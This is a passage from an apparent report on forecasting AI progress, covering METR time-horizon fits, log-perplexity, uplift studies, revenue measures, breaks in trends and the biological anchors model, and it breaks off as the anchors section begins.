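Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the length at which that chance is 50%, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and it gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

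horizon at p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At p = 0.8 the bracket equals 1/4. The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon if β = 1, but (1/4)^1.67, or about a tenth, if β = 0.6. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of three hours with β = 1 and a little over one hour with β = 0.6. METR found something close to the latter for Claude Opus 4.6.

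The difference grows quickly as the required success rate rises. At 99% success, the same 12-hour model would have a horizon of about seven minutes with β = 1 and about 20 seconds with β = 0.6. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. A forecast of time horizons should at least state the success rate, and a hospital or a bank should probably ignore the 50% figure.

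A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The agent's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on any one task may be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, as a freelancer might be, so an employee who already knew the code would often need much less time.

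### Where time horizons become unreliable

Horizons are hardest to measure for the strongest models because few test tasks are long enough to make them fail. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number taking eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Even so, Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the following month's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR began warning that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

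METR also tested how much its own choices affected the Opus 4.6 estimate. Excluding public tasks cut the 50% horizon from 12 hours to about seven, mostly because of a handful of research tasks on which the model did extremely well. In another test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This strictly improved the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell to nine hours. The failures on short tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, and a shallow curve drops below 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon, however, almost doubled.

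The human task times are also imprecise. METR thinks 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the suite are more likely to be overestimates, which inflates the strongest models' measured horizons. Correcting for this might lower their 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found a bias in the opposite direction because METR ignores failed human attempts. Counting them would raise horizons by 28–47%.

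ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all the variants tried, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't affect the growth rate. Forecasters can therefore trust the growth of METR's series more than its level. This is less helpful for forecasting when models will reach a threshold such as "one working week", because that also depends on the level.

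Even the growth rate depends on treating each doubling as the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Horizons could rise quickly between 2 and 30 minutes without any change in the pace of research.

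A model's measured horizon also depends on which tasks are in the suite and how people were timed on them. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original suite had only a few tasks of two to four hours, mostly cybersecurity contests, so a developer could have lengthened its model's horizon by training on such contests. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports that METR let people use AI help on some of the longest tasks. Without that help, the same people would have taken longer, which would give the same models longer horizons.

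### Harder tasks and work that needs judgement

On 20 November 2026, METR released a harder set of tasks, which adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' (2026) *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". *The Information* reported that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

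The models did much worse when the work called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

"Useful to METR" is a demanding standard, and many human proposals would presumably fail it. Still, there is good reason to expect the pattern, because reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt. Scoring is easy when a program either runs or crashes, and hard when someone is choosing a research direction that may take a year to show results. The old suite included only tasks that a computer could score, so it left out most of the work where models are weak.

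OpenAI's figures also show uneven performance by its own agents, but the results do not divide neatly between checkable work and work that needs judgement. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Engineers can test inference code, at least in principle, so something else must make those tasks hard, perhaps their size or the unwritten knowledge they require.

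### Why company horizons are so much shorter

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google published estimates of how long a task their agents could complete in the companies' own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these internal horizons with benchmark horizons for the same models, all at 80% success. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also reconstructed the longest benchmark horizon of any model on 1 September as 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

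Twelve minutes is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of its agents. On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A follow-up of 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives measures such as agent use, its cost relative to researchers' pay, code written and experiments run. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents now finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help.

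The logistic curve can reconcile these numbers. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time at 12 minutes and 46% of the time at around three hours, then β is about 0.6 and the 50% horizon is a little over two hours. With a slope that shallow, the agent would still finish about one in eight tasks of 50 hours. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that its agents had completed tasks of several days, even if most such attempts failed. This is only a rough check, because it assumes that both figures describe the same kind of work in the same period. It also suggests that the gap is smaller at 50% success, perhaps twentyfold, with a horizon of a working week on METR's tasks and about two hours inside OpenAI.

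Agent failures explain only part of the remaining gap. The benchmark figures in Naam's comparison are extrapolated from ECI scores, so they carry the errors of both measures. METR times people who are new to the code, while a company's researchers know their own, so a job that takes an OpenAI employee 12 minutes might take METR's contractors an hour. Some requests inside a company may also be impossible, whereas benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks. Naam answers this objection in an addendum. Anthropic has not published comparable data, and its agents may do better.

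But the gap is far too large for bookkeeping to explain, and Naam is right that it should worry anyone who turns benchmark horizons directly into forecasts about jobs or research. Real work is messier than a test, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The benchmark figure may be the better guide to misuse, since an attacker can set up a clean task, try it fifty times and keep the one success. The internal figure is more useful to an employer who needs the job done properly at the first attempt.

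### Log-perplexity

Developers can calculate log-perplexity before a model has learned to do any task on request. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester looks up the probability that the model assigned to each token after "I", given the text before it. Suppose these were 10% for "really", 50% for "like" and 20% for "chocolate". Their negative natural logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61, and the log-perplexity is the average of these, 1.54. A perfect predictor would score 0. GPT-4o's score of about 0.90 on OpenAI's code means it typically gave the correct token a probability of around 41%.

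Models are not about to hit a ceiling on this measure, and Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained informative while many benchmarks became obsolete. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool because developers can use it to predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds later.

That is why GPT-4o and o3 can have nearly the same loss but very different ECI scores. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o3, at its high setting, scores 2.51. They convert these scores to time horizons of about 7 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes. A forecaster tracking only loss would have seen almost no progress, even though the time horizon grew about fifteenfold.

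Comparisons between developers are harder still, because each splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage, and the logarithms add up to 90 for both. If one model's tokenizer (the program that splits the text) produces 100 tokens and the other's produces 80, their log-perplexities will be 0.90 and 1.13. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this if both developers tested on the same text, but OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own code, which competitors do not have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI's series may not correct for its own change of tokenizer before GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may come from the way OpenAI measured it, and the company admits that the sample is small.

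When OpenAI published its figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Even a perfect series would leave forecasters with this problem. A forecast that loss will reach 0.7 in 2027 is precise, but an official can't yet use it to tell what a model will do.

### Uplift

Uplift matters most to forecasters who think AI will speed up its own development. The cleanest way to measure it is a randomised trial in which workers may use AI on some tasks but not others. METR ran one in early 2025 with experienced open-source programmers. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents. The programmers' misjudgement remains relevant because many uplift figures still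 come from asking people.

Another common shortcut is to count the work that agents do. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's claim that its agents do three days of work for every day that one of its researchers works. Research speeds up by less than this fourfold increase in work, because agents don't speed up every step. Suppose coding takes up half of a project and agents make it ten times as fast, while choosing experiments and waiting for results take as long as before. The project then needs 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, an uplift of 1.8. If the coding took no time at all, the uplift would still be only 2. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind its numbers.

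An evaluator with access to a company's internal data can do better, but may not be able to publish the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine internal information but kept the right to remove anything confidential. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Newsroom America reports the headline result as a possible doubling of the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Readers can use the result as an informed opinion, but they can't recalculate it, and nobody has promised to publish new estimates regularly.

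### Revenue and adoption

Revenue is hard to fake for long, and it shows that customers find a product worth paying for. Private AI companies usually report annualised revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. This overstates the year's actual sales when revenue is growing fast. Listed companies have to publish regular accounts, so Anthropic's recent stock-market listing should make its revenue easier to track.

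Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, and AI prices have fallen steeply, so revenue can fall even as use grows. If the price of a query drops to a tenth while customers make five times as many, revenue halves. Revenue can also rise without any new capability, because a company has persuaded existing customers to spend more. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers run up $23,000 a day on coding agents. A few such users could add more to a company's revenue than thousands of ordinary subscribers, but would barely affect a survey of how many people use AI.

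The results of adoption surveys depend on what counts as use. From 2023 the US Census Bureau asked firms every two weeks whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". A bakery owner whose assistant drafts emails with a chatbot could reasonably answer yes or no. Surveys also tend not to distinguish an employee who tries a chatbot once from one who hands over half the job to it.

Revenue and adoption both lag behind capability, but a labour ministry or a tax authority has to forecast that delay anyway.

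### A thin record, mostly from one source

Combining several measures, for instance by predicting time horizons from training compute, might avoid the faults of each, but Costa tried to build such a forecast and found too little evidence to support it. Of the 62 systems, 43 had a compute estimate and 26 had a METR horizon, but only seven had both. None of the open-weight systems had a horizon, and most of the closed ones had no compute figure. A line fitted to seven models can't show whether compute, better algorithms or longer running times produced the gains.

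The capability evidence also comes from very few sources. METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%. Costa calculates that the record is about as diverse as if fewer than two equally large sources had produced it. If METR's timings are too long, all 52 results share the error, and so do any forecasts that convert ECI points into hours. Costa selected the 62 systems for this purpose, so the percentages would differ in another sample.

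Changes to the measures also create breaks in the data. Using seven models tested on both the original METR suite and the January 2026 version, Costa found that a doubling on the old suite corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. A forecaster who joined the two series without adjustment would have mistaken some of the effect of changing the test for faster progress.

Costa asks forecasters to state the benchmark version, the tools and computing budget the model may use, and how they will link old results to new ones. Linking results already matters for published forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. As of May, METR's suite could reliably measure horizons only up to 16 hours, which is below most of that range, so whoever scores the forecast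 will have to decide whether the harder tasks of November count.

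## Projecting a measure forward and allowing for breaks in the trend

Most path forecasts begin by extending a past trend. The forecaster picks a scale and a period, fits a curve, estimates the uncertainty, and checks how well the same method would have predicted known results. Finally, the forecaster asks what could break the trend. Sarma and colleagues note that extrapolation has worked reasonably well in related fields, such as with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. But Moore's law is supported by decades of data, while METR's time horizons go back only to a model from 2019.

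### Choosing the scale, the data and the window

A trend is easiest to fit on a scale where the past data form a straight line. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 50% to 73% in a year. Extending a straight line through the raw scores gives 96% a year later and an impossible 119% the year after. On the log-odds (logit) scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), the same rise is a gain of one unit, and two more years at that rate bring the score to 88% and then 95%.

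A logarithmic scale suits quantities that grow by multiplying, such as compute, revenue and time horizons. The ECI needs no conversion because its formula already uses log-odds. Log-perplexity is already an average of logarithms, but a straight line through it can't continue for long. If it fell by 0.156 a year, the rate METR measured for OpenAI's models in 2026, a score of 0.90 would reach zero in less than six years, and a model could score zero only if the text were completely predictable.

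The forecaster must also decide which models to include. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepared the same data in four ways: only the models that set a record, all main numbered releases from three leading companies, the best score to date on each day, and a line drawn between successive records. The line corrects for the timing of releases, since a company that splits one improvement across several models would otherwise seem to be progressing faster. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

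A long window averages out noise but may include years when progress worked differently. METR originally found that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis of METR's newer data, puts the doubling time at 4.3 months. Part of the difference comes from the new test suite. In Costa's comparison of the old and new suites, the switch alone would shorten a seven-month doubling time to about 5.8 months. Most of the rest probably comes from leaving out the older, slower years.

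### A worked example

In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, gives the exact figure for that model, Claude Opus 4.5, as 4 hours 50 minutes. If the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every D months, then after t months it is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/D)

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
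|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 16 hours | 54 hours |
| 4 months | 40 hours | 320 hours |
| 3.6 months | 50 hours | 510 hours |

Assuming a doubling time of four months instead of seven raises the one-year forecast by a factor of 2.4 and the two-year forecast by a factor of six. Cotra settled on a forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, which implies a doubling time of 5.3 months, but a month later she thought that forecast was too low.

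Small errors in the doubling time also grow as the forecast extends further. Shortening a four-month doubling time by 10%, to 3.6 months, adds 10 hours to the forecast after one year and 190 after two. ErnestScribbler's variants of METR's analysis all changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but ErnestScribbler also describes a possible bias that can't be checked with the public data. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, the human times for those tasks are too short, and the doubling time could be wrong.

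The forecaster can produce a range by running the formula with several plausible doubling times. The reanalysis gives a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months for the doubling time, which implies a horizon of 26 to 47 hours after one year and 130 to 450 hours after two. These ranges are too narrow because they cover only uncertainty about the slope, and individual models also land above or below the trend. In February, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, which the four-month trend would not have reached until June.

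The forecast range becomes very wide over three years. Ho and colleagues extended their capability scale from October 2025 to October 2028 and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call this forecast naive and point out that the trend may already have changed.

### Why different curves fit the same data

All of these ranges assume exponential growth. Suppose a model's horizon was 5 minutes two years ago and is 5 hours today. The invented curves below all pass through those two points.

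| Year | Exponential | Faster than exponential | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| One year ago | 38 minutes | 32 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Now | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| In one year | 40 hours | 67 hours | 22 hours |
| In two years | 320 hours | 1,280 hours | 37 hours |

The curves disagree about the past only over a horizon that they put between 32 and 39 minutes, and the error in a single model's horizon is easily larger than that gap. Two years ahead, the highest forecast is 35 times the lowest. An S-curve far below its ceiling grows by a nearly constant percentage, so its early part is almost exponential. The faster-than-exponential curve bends upwards on a logarithmic scale, but a gentle bend looks straight over a short stretch.

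The reanalysis of METR's data ran into this problem. It gave every model an ability and every task a difficulty, which depended on the time humans take plus some random variation. It then let ability follow one of four curves over time, and all four fitted about equally well. With exponential growth, models reach a 50% horizon of one month in September 2028, on average. With a quadratic curve that bends upwards, they reach it in November 2027. With a saturating curve, they almost never reach it. The reanalysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the estimate of that date barely moved from the starting assumption, so the data provided little information about it.

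A METR researcher objected in the comments that the sharply bending curves would probably fit badly if the author included models going back to 2019. The author added them, and the four curves still fitted about equally well. Smooth curves of any kind fitted poorly around a visible kink in 2024.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a plateau at least as well as an exponential. They fitted an S-curve to 15 record-setting models and found that its inflection point, where growth in hours per month starts to slow, had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's average squared error was about a twelfth of the METR exponential's. However, this test favoured the S-curve, because they had chosen it to minimise errors in the raw time horizons, while METR had fitted the logarithms. They acknowledge that the two are not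 directly comparable.

This simple S-curve failed almost at once. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes two months after that point, so the ceiling was probably no higher than about four and a half hours. Opus 4.5 had already passed that level, and Opus 4.6 far exceeded it in the month the paper appeared.

Their second model treats the time horizon as a product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for the reasoning that developers add by further training. They estimate that base models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens. No flattening had appeared by December. In late November, Kinniment and colleagues still described the capabilities relevant to AI research as improving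 rapidly.

The reasoning behind this model matters even though its date looks wrong. While several components are in the early part of their S-curves, their growth rates add up and their product grows exponentially. When a component levels off, its share of the growth is lost until a new one replaces it. Anyone who extends the exponential is therefore assuming that new methods will keep arriving on time. Ge and colleagues accept that this may happen, since breakthroughs were common over the past decade. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, and did not offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

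### Testing a method on past data

In a backtest, the forecaster fits a method to older data only and compares its predictions with newer results. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, backtested six methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They then predicted the second, third and fourth groups in turn, each time fitting the methods to all the earlier groups. They counted errors only for models at the frontier.

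Two of the methods predicted a benchmark score directly from either training compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability with a straight line, then converted it into a benchmark score with an S-curve. One general measure was the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The other was the first principal component, the single number that best summarises a model's results on many benchmarks. The table gives the typical miss in percentage points, measured as root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight.

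| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method typically missed by about 8 percentage points, so with a forecast of 60%, the result would often have been between 52% and 68%. Release date was a better predictor than compute whenever there was an intermediate step, perhaps because it also reflects algorithmic progress. Each group had few frontier models, though, so the ranking of the methods is not very reliable.

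Pimpale and colleagues then used release date and Arena ratings to forecast how well AI agents would do in January 2026. They forecast 54% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple set-up and 87% with the best available tools and prompts. The set-up changed the score by far more than the typical error in the backtest. In their data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple set-up and 62% with the best public one.

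The backtest also covered only question-answering tests, so we can infer little from its errors about forecasts for agents that work through a task in many steps. Every backtest is limited because a method can do well over several years in which nothing important changed and then fail at the first break in the trend.

### Jumps, steeper slopes and changes of mix

A break can be a jump, which raises the level once, or a change of slope, which keeps widening the gap from the old trend. Suppose a new training method triples time horizons but they continue to double every seven months. AI then stays 11 months ahead of the old trend. If the doubling time instead falls from seven months to four, horizons are 2.4 times the old trend after one year and more than 14 times after three. A jump and a change of slope can look the same for several months.

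*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong post, argues for a jump in the trend. Developers had been using very little compute for reinforcement learning compared with pretraining, so they could increase it quickly. Once reinforcement learning compute catches up with pretraining compute, it can grow only as fast as total compute. The post estimates that if this acceleration ended soon, it would have moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

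The growth rate of a total can also rise without any of its parts growing faster. Suppose one company earns 90 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. Something like this happened to the revenue of the leading AI companies. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share rose. Forecasters who extend each company's revenue separately can avoid mistaking this shift in shares for faster growth at the companies themselves, though they still have to judge how long tenfold growth can last.

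Before looking for the cause of an apparent break, a forecaster should check that the break is real. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* set out to test whether two joined lines fit METR's data better than one. A commenter replied that they always will, since the second line can at worst continue the first and can usually bend to meet the last point. A fair test has to penalise the two-line model for its extra parameters, or compare both models on data they were not fitted to.

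### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI ran a test of the second kind in April 2026. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure, it compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted every curve to the early data, measured the errors on later results, then added one more observation and repeated. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

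On three of the four measures, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up. The best forecasts on those three came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast, so the break was both a jump and a change of slope. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. A forecaster in early 2024 couldn't have used the two-line method because there were no reasoning models to fit the second line to.

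WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions developers had not been training for. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest break in the trend. Still, the three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Assuming the same acceleration in law or management would be risky.

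Some of the change in time horizons may come from the test, because in 2024 the best models crossed much of Fithian's easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. This can't be the main explanation, because horizons kept growing quickly above 30 minutes, and the mathematics index, which doesn't use human times, also sped up.

The acceleration also came mostly from one company. In late 2026, nostalgebraist separated the ECI records by developer in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and for a while they set most of the records. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not change that year but roughly doubled in late 2025, and its models then took the lead. A forecaster looking only at the best score might conclude that AI had sped up twice and was now improving four times as fast, although each company's rate had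 roughly doubled only once.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's log-perplexity had a much sharper break in February 2026, when its rate of decline rose from 0.022 to 0.156 a year. Cotra and Denain left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit, so the steep line does not depend on it. The new rate is about seven times the old one, but that ratio depends on how one fits the lines. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR considers a ratio anywhere from about four to ten consistent with the data.

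The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation. OpenAI had tried and failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then use its accumulated improvements and computing power in a few large training runs close together. gw does not insist that this explanation is true, but considers it the one to accept unless another is better.

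OpenAI's own figures fit this explanation well. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss, and that the improvement starts with GPT-5.3. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, also supports it. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026 too, but that the change is less clear, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat. One would expect this difference if only OpenAI had a backlog. The comparison is rough because the companies measured loss on different text.

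The two readings lead to different forecasts for 2027. If the new slope lasts, OpenAI's loss will fall by another 0.156 in a year. If 2026 was a one-time catch-up, the better guide is the average since 2022, which is between 0.04 and 0.05 a year. That is about twice the old slope and less than a third of the new one. Two or three more base models should show which reading is closer, provided OpenAI publishes their loss.

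There are also reasons to expect the fast pace to last. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the article in which OpenAI released the data, treats progress on this measure as central to the course of AI. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of new training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI helping to discover them. Even if a backlog explains the fall in 2026, fast progress of another kind could follow.

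### Why other measures show no break in 2026

If base models had suddenly started improving much faster, general capability scores should have too, but Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, shows a break in early 2026. Noise is not enough to explain this. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.3 Codex, from February, runs from 153.7 to 159.7. The best ECI score was rising by about 15 points a year at the time, so the interval covers about five months of progress. Noise of that size could mask a small acceleration for a few months, but hardly a very large one for most of a year.

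METR researchers suggested an answer in a research note of 5 December 2026. Models differ in how well they predict each token, which log-perplexity measures, and in how well they use many tokens together, for example to plan a solution, check it and start again. The ECI and the MCI let models write at length, so scores on them depend on both abilities. On this account, OpenAI's models improved mostly at using many tokens together during 2024 and 2025, and more at basic prediction in 2026. The combined effect could then rise steadily while each ability improved in bursts.

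METR presents this as a possible explanation, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. The explanation fits GPT-4o and o3, which have almost equal losses but very different scores. It also resembles Ge and colleagues' description of an exponential made of successive S-curves. It does not explain why the second source of progress arrived just as the first was slowing, or whether anything will follow when pretraining slows again. If the explanation is right, a general index is easier to extrapolate than loss, but the index may not show when its growth has come to depend on a single source.

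### Whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, concerns a break in the trend that could reinforce itself. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

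METR guessed that AI's help might account for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress doubled and the contributions simply add up, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but it had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. In informal polls, some staff put the figure as high as twelvefold, but METR gave the polls little weight because the answers were hasty.

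Outsiders can't check most of this. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it removed the evidence to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but the missing evidence would help readers decide between AI assistance and other causes.

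The scores METR could publish can be interpreted in other ways. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the points well. METR had argued only against a jump with no change of slope. nostalgebraist suspects that the whole break is the reasoning speed-up of 2024, which reached Anthropic a year late. Anthropic's speed-up was about as large as OpenAI's, and nobody attributed OpenAI's to coding agents, which were too weak at the time.

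The similar size suggests, but does not show, that the causes were the same. Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so nostalgebraist's account holds only if the large increase in reinforcement learning came well after that. METR's account has the advantage that coding agents had become good enough to help by late 2025. But METR also thinks that factors unrelated to AI probably contributed to the gains of late 2025, and that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own.

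The cause of the speedup matters more for the forecast than its exact size. If the cause is an increase in reinforcement learning, the pace doubles once and may fall back when the increase ends. If the cause is AI assistance, better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, and the trend could steepen again. The evidence METR was able to publish makes it hard to justify relying on either explanation alone.

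### Putting the chance of a break into the forecast

A forecaster can allow for breaks by giving some weight to other slopes. METR's time horizons show one clear break in about seven years, and the ECI and OpenAI's loss each show one in about four. As a crude starting point, that suggests a given measure has a roughly 15–25% chance of a break in any year. The estimate is weak because it rests on three breaks, and reasoning models probably caused two of them.

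In the worked example, suppose the forecaster gives an 80% chance that the five-hour horizon continues to double every four months, a 10% chance that the doubling time returns to seven months, and a 10% chance that it drops to two and a half months. After a year, the horizon would be 40, 16 or about 140 hours, respectively. The central forecast is still 40 hours, but the middle 90% of outcomes now runs from 16 to about 140 hours, compared with 26 to 47 when only the slope was uncertain.

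The forecaster should adjust these weights to whatever drives the measure in question. Slower growth in spending on chips would reduce both pretraining and reinforcement learning, while a new test suite can change the slope of a time-horizon trend even if the models stay the same. Companies may also break a trend deliberately. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits to log-perplexity and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss would then fall in steps, and the timing of each step would depend on progress in safety research. Kaplan warns that limits on pretraining would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, so a forecast of the ECI might need much less revision than a forecast of loss.

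## Turning a path into an arrival date

On a path with steady growth, the wait for a milestone is the number of doublings still needed divided by the number of doublings per year. Published endpoint models use the same calculation, but give ranges for these numbers and split the growth rate into parts. Setting the threshold a thousand times too high adds about ten doublings, which do not take long on a fast path. An error in the growth rate stretches or shrinks the entire wait. The main error in the best-known endpoint model of the early 2020s was in its growth rate, although critics mostly attacked its thresholds.

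### The biological anchors model, step by step

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra asked when a developer could afford the compute to train a single model that would amount to transformative AI. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, a guide to the report, divides the calculation into how much compute such a model would need with 2020 algorithms and when someone could pay for it.

Nobody knew the answer to the first half of the question. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into making one. The amount depends on what counts as the brain's training, so she used six different answers, called anchors.

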